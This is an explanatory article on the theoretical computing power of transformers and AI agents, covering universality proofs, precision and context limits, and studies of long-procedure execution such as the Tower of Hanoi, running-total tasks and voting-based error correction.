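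These proofs reduce the use of one resource by using more of another. In the table, *t* is the simulated machine's running time and *s* is its memory use. The entries omit constant factors.

| Proof | Attention | Bits per number | Layers and vector length | Tokens for *t* steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Saturated | log *t* | Fixed | *t* |
| Qiu and colleagues | Saturated | log *t* | Fixed | *t* log *t* |
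| Li and Wang, first proof | Saturated | Fixed | Fixed | *t* × *s* |
| Li and Wang, faster proof | Saturated | Fixed | Fixed | *t* × *s*^*c* |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | *t* | Fixed | Exponential in *t* |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, without summaries | Softmax | log log *t* | Grow with log *t* | *t* |

Brösamle and Eckstein also tested whether precision or size matters more in practice. They trained small transformers to imitate a standard search algorithm on difficult Sudoku puzzles. Six-layer models trained on chains of up to 16,384 tokens performed badly on the long chains. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, but adding two layers gave good accuracy. This indicates that size was the bottleneck, at least in this setting, as their theorem suggests.

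Summaries helped even more. A 12-layer model that wrote summaries solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which took one million to nine million tokens each. It had trained only on puzzles needing at most 4,096 tokens.

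## What the results do not show about real models

Both replies need resources that can grow without limit. Schuurmans needs external memory, and Merrill and Sabharwal need a longer window and more precise numbers for longer texts. A deployed model has a fixed window and a fixed number format. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) compares eight models released between February and April 2026, and none has a window larger than about a million tokens. One, Qwen3.6-27B, has a native window of 262,000 tokens that users can extend to about a million.

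### Is the limit part of the model?

In the first version of his blog post *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (April 2023), the neuroscientist Hessameddin Akhlaghpour called it "easy to prove that transformers aren't Turing-complete", arguing that a finite-state machine can simulate any transformer. He later withdrew the argument because attention applies the same weights to every pair of tokens, so the weights do not limit the number of tokens. A transformer may perform badly on texts longer than those it was trained on, but he regards that as a separate matter of training.

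He still disputes the universality proofs. The revised post, current as of October 2024, examines sixteen papers. By his count, five wrongly claim universality, eight prove it for models that differ from transformers in critical ways, and three make no such claim but are easy to misread. The groups overlap. He does not object to precision that grows but stays finite, because a user can always switch to longer numbers, just as they can to a computer with more memory.

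Cui and colleagues do object that a proof describes a family of ever larger models, rather than one fixed system, if it needs a longer window or more bits for longer inputs. They define a fixed system as a transformer with set weights, window and precision, together with a rule for choosing tokens and a context manager, the software that decides which tokens the model sees when the text exceeds its window. They compare such a family of models to a family of circuits. If a Turing machine solves a problem in *T* steps, then for each input length some circuit with about *T*² gates solves it too, but that does not make any single circuit universal. By this standard, the proofs by Merrill and Sabharwal and by Li and Wang show how many resources a computation needs, but not whether one deployed model is universal.

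What a fixed system can compute depends on its context manager. The last two rows of the table rest on Schuurmans's two constructions.

| What the context manager does | What the system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary | At most regular languages |
| Removes one token from the front of a queue and appends one at the end | Whatever a Turing machine can compute with memory proportional to the input |
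| Does the same, but can append two tokens | Whatever any Turing machine can compute |
| Reads and writes an external memory | Whatever any Turing machine can compute |

A system that summarises earlier text retains only what fits in its window, so a finite automaton can simulate it. It cannot recognise palindromes of every length or check every binary addition. The summarising transformer of Brösamle and Eckstein avoids this limit only because it grows with the memory it needs. Coding assistants such as Claude Code also summarise long sessions, but they can write files, which gives them an external memory.

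For the one-token queue, Cui and colleagues prove that a transformer with a window of only two tokens can use all the memory that the text provides.

### Laptops and brains are finite too

By the counting argument, laptops and brains are finite automata too. People still usefully describe a laptop as universal because its program need not change when someone adds memory. A sorting program that runs out of memory with 8 gigabytes may finish, unchanged, with 16. There is a limit to how much memory can be added this way, since a processor with 16-bit addresses can directly access only 64 kilobytes.

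Schuurmans's first system passes the same test, because the dictionary can grow while the model and its 29 prompts stay the same. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer passes only partly, because its weights can stay the same but its numbers need more bits. Akhlaghpour would count the extra bits as a hardware upgrade, while Cui and colleagues would count them as a new model.

In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (September 2026), Qiao, Yu and colleagues show that the extra bits matter. They let a single transformer read inputs of any length and write a chain of thought, but they fix its precision. They prove that no such transformer can solve, for every input, a problem in which repeating part of the input a different number of times always changes the answer. Arithmetic is an example, since 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on all have different sums. With a fixed number of digits, the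 encoding of token positions eventually repeats and small attention weights round to zero. Removing the cap on the window is therefore not enough for universality.

Unlimited precision helps less than one might expect. Qiao and colleagues prove that in a transformer with *L* layers reading *n* tokens, changing one earlier token shifts the final scores by at most a constant times

(ln *n*)^(*L*−1) / *n*.

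The effect of a single token on the transformer's output shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer, yet a single digit can change the answer to a sum. On long enough inputs, the transformer cannot keep the right token's score ahead of the runner-up's by any fixed margin, so software that selects tokens at random will sometimes pick a wrong one. The theorem does not contradict Merrill and Sabharwal, because it covers a design with softmax attention and no layer norm, whereas they use saturated attention and rely on layer norm to rescale small numbers. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether an unlimited-precision transformer is universal if no margin is required.

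Merrill and Sabharwal's positive result concerns agents, systems that call a model repeatedly and store results between calls. For every Turing machine, they construct an agent that simulates it. One transformer decides whether to stop, another applies a single rule of the machine, and simple tools update the memory. The transformers do not have to grow with the input. Schuurmans's result is similar, but he tested a trained model, while Merrill and Sabharwal choose the weights themselves.

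### Expressible and learnable

Merrill and Sabharwal themselves caution that their constructions do not directly imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) closed part of this gap in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*. They analysed a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. They prove that it learns, on short problems, to apply a series of actions to a starting state and write down each new state. How far this skill extends to longer problems depends on the actions.

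In the easier case, exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, as with turns of a dial with six positions. A model trained on short problems can then solve much longer ones. In the harder case, the model tracks one object through a series of shuffles. Many different shuffles move an object from one given position to another, which makes it harder for attention to single out the relevant step. The model can then solve problems only up to a fixed multiple of the training length.

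Self-training overcomes this limit. The model solves problems of one length, trains on its own chains of thought and can then solve problems twice as long. Repeating this extends it to the maximum length the setting allows. Tracking shuffles of five objects lies outside TC0 if TC0 differs from NC1, so Huang and colleagues describe this as the first proof that training can take a constant-depth transformer beyond TC0. The proof applies to a very small model and an artificial task.

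Qiao and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, training has zero probability of producing a transformer that does arithmetic correctly at every length. The assumptions are that the trained weights follow a continuous probability distribution, and that the number of acceptable chains of thought for an input of length *n* grows more slowly than roughly √*n*. This result is compatible with the guarantee by Huang and colleagues, which stops at a maximum length. Together, the two results suggest that training can extend a procedure to much longer inputs without making it exact for all inputs.

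### Long procedures in practice

Even a model that has learned a procedure can make mistakes while carrying it out. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent and a single error ruins the run, then a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. With 99.9% accuracy per step, the model has an even chance of completing 693 steps. At 99.99%, the number rises to 6,931 steps, so small gains in accuracy per step allow much longer runs.

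The best-known measurements come from Apple, where Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of *n* disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did well with few disks, but they began to fail at about eight disks, or 255 moves, and their accuracy fell to near zero as the number grew. Near the point where accuracy collapsed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help.

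Critics questioned whether this was a failure of reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), from the same month, reports a preliminary test in which the models had to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks instead of listing the moves themselves. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they could reproduce the algorithm, but writing a well-known program is a different task from executing it.

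Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found a flaw in another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river by boat. The puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs when the boat holds three people, yet Apple's researchers had tested such cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on solvable versions with as many as 100 pairs. The flaw cannot explain every failure, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Gemini also still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when it had to produce only a few moves at a time.

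Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed planning from the task. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then a series of words, and asked for the running total. They measured how many words a model could handle in one response with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model | Steps in one response |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
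| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without a chain of thought, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six. This result fits Merrill and Sabharwal's emphasis on intermediate tokens, although Sinha and colleagues note that a model could in theory add the numbers in parallel.

They also found that errors are not independent. When they inserted wrong answers earlier in the conversation, models without a chain of thought made more mistakes later. The Qwen3 models they tested with thinking switched on did not have this problem.

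Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits the data poorly. They ran about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks with two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek R1. In their model, small errors in attention accumulate over the text, and the output goes wrong once the total crosses a threshold. Accuracy therefore stays near 100% on short tasks and drops on longer ones. A formula with two adjustable numbers matched most of the data, including a version of the Tower of Hanoi in which the prompt gave the rule for every move. They conclude that accumulated noise explains the collapse in accuracy better than a failure of reasoning does. A good fit does not prove that mechanism, and the formula failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it worked when the prompt prescribed a method of adding.

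### What error correction changes

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without a long chain of thought, to complete the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned one move and the new position. The software discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted and repeated each call until one answer led every other by three votes.

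If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, a lead of *k* votes gives the right result with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

For a model that is right 99.9% of the time, this changes the chance of a perfect run as follows.

| Required lead | 1,000 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no correction) | 37% | Less than 1 in 10^455 |
| 2 votes | 99.9% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

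The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one and repeated calls do not keep making the same mistake. One step in the experiment needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers also supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves, so the result shows that the whole system executed the task reliably, but the model did no planning. The list of moves alone would not have fitted into a million-token window.

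Qiao and colleagues divided a task without voting and saw a smaller gain. Their test set had 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. GLM4.5-air answered 72.9% correctly in a single response and 83.4% when software stored the expression and the model carried out one operation at a time. Since 30 operations fit in any modern context window, the gain comes from the model making fewer mistakes and is not evidence for their theorem about unlimited inputs.

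Keeping track of the state remains difficult when the model does it alone. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 128-bit code. This took 196 calls to exact tools, and the model had to carry four 32-bit numbers correctly from call to call. With one provider, 34 of 105 runs produced a code and 21 of those codes were correct, so the success rate over all runs was 20%. The success rate collapsed when the model's earlier reasoning was removed from its context. In a variant where a second copy of the model did the arithmetic, runs in which the first copy had miscopied a number still failed even when all of the second copy's mistakes were corrected.

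Some evidence suggests that newer models carry out algorithms in their chains of thought. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded on the paper's planning tasks and used thinking tokens in proportion to the number of logical steps. Summaries of the model's reasoning also appear to follow a step-by-step procedure, though a summary is only indirect evidence of what the model computes.

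### From computing power to intelligence

A system can be universal, meaning that it can run any algorithm, without being intelligent. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update at once. A cell becomes 0 if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0, or if it and both its neighbours are 1. Otherwise it becomes 1. Matthew Cook's proof, published in 2004, shows that this rule is universal if someone encodes the algorithm and its input in the starting row. The rule does not find a suitable algorithm, and finding one is much of what people want from an intelligent system.

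Strict universality also cannot be necessary for intelligence, if humans are intelligent, because it requires unlimited memory and brains are finite. AI provides a recent example. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, 2026, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*). The computers that ran the model had finite memory, so by the counting argument the whole system was a finite automaton.

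One proof does not establish general intelligence, and it does not show that a one-pass transformer could have found the same result. An intelligent system still plausibly needs enough memory and enough consecutive steps for the problems it faces. How much is enough depends on the problem, and a system can have enough without being universal.
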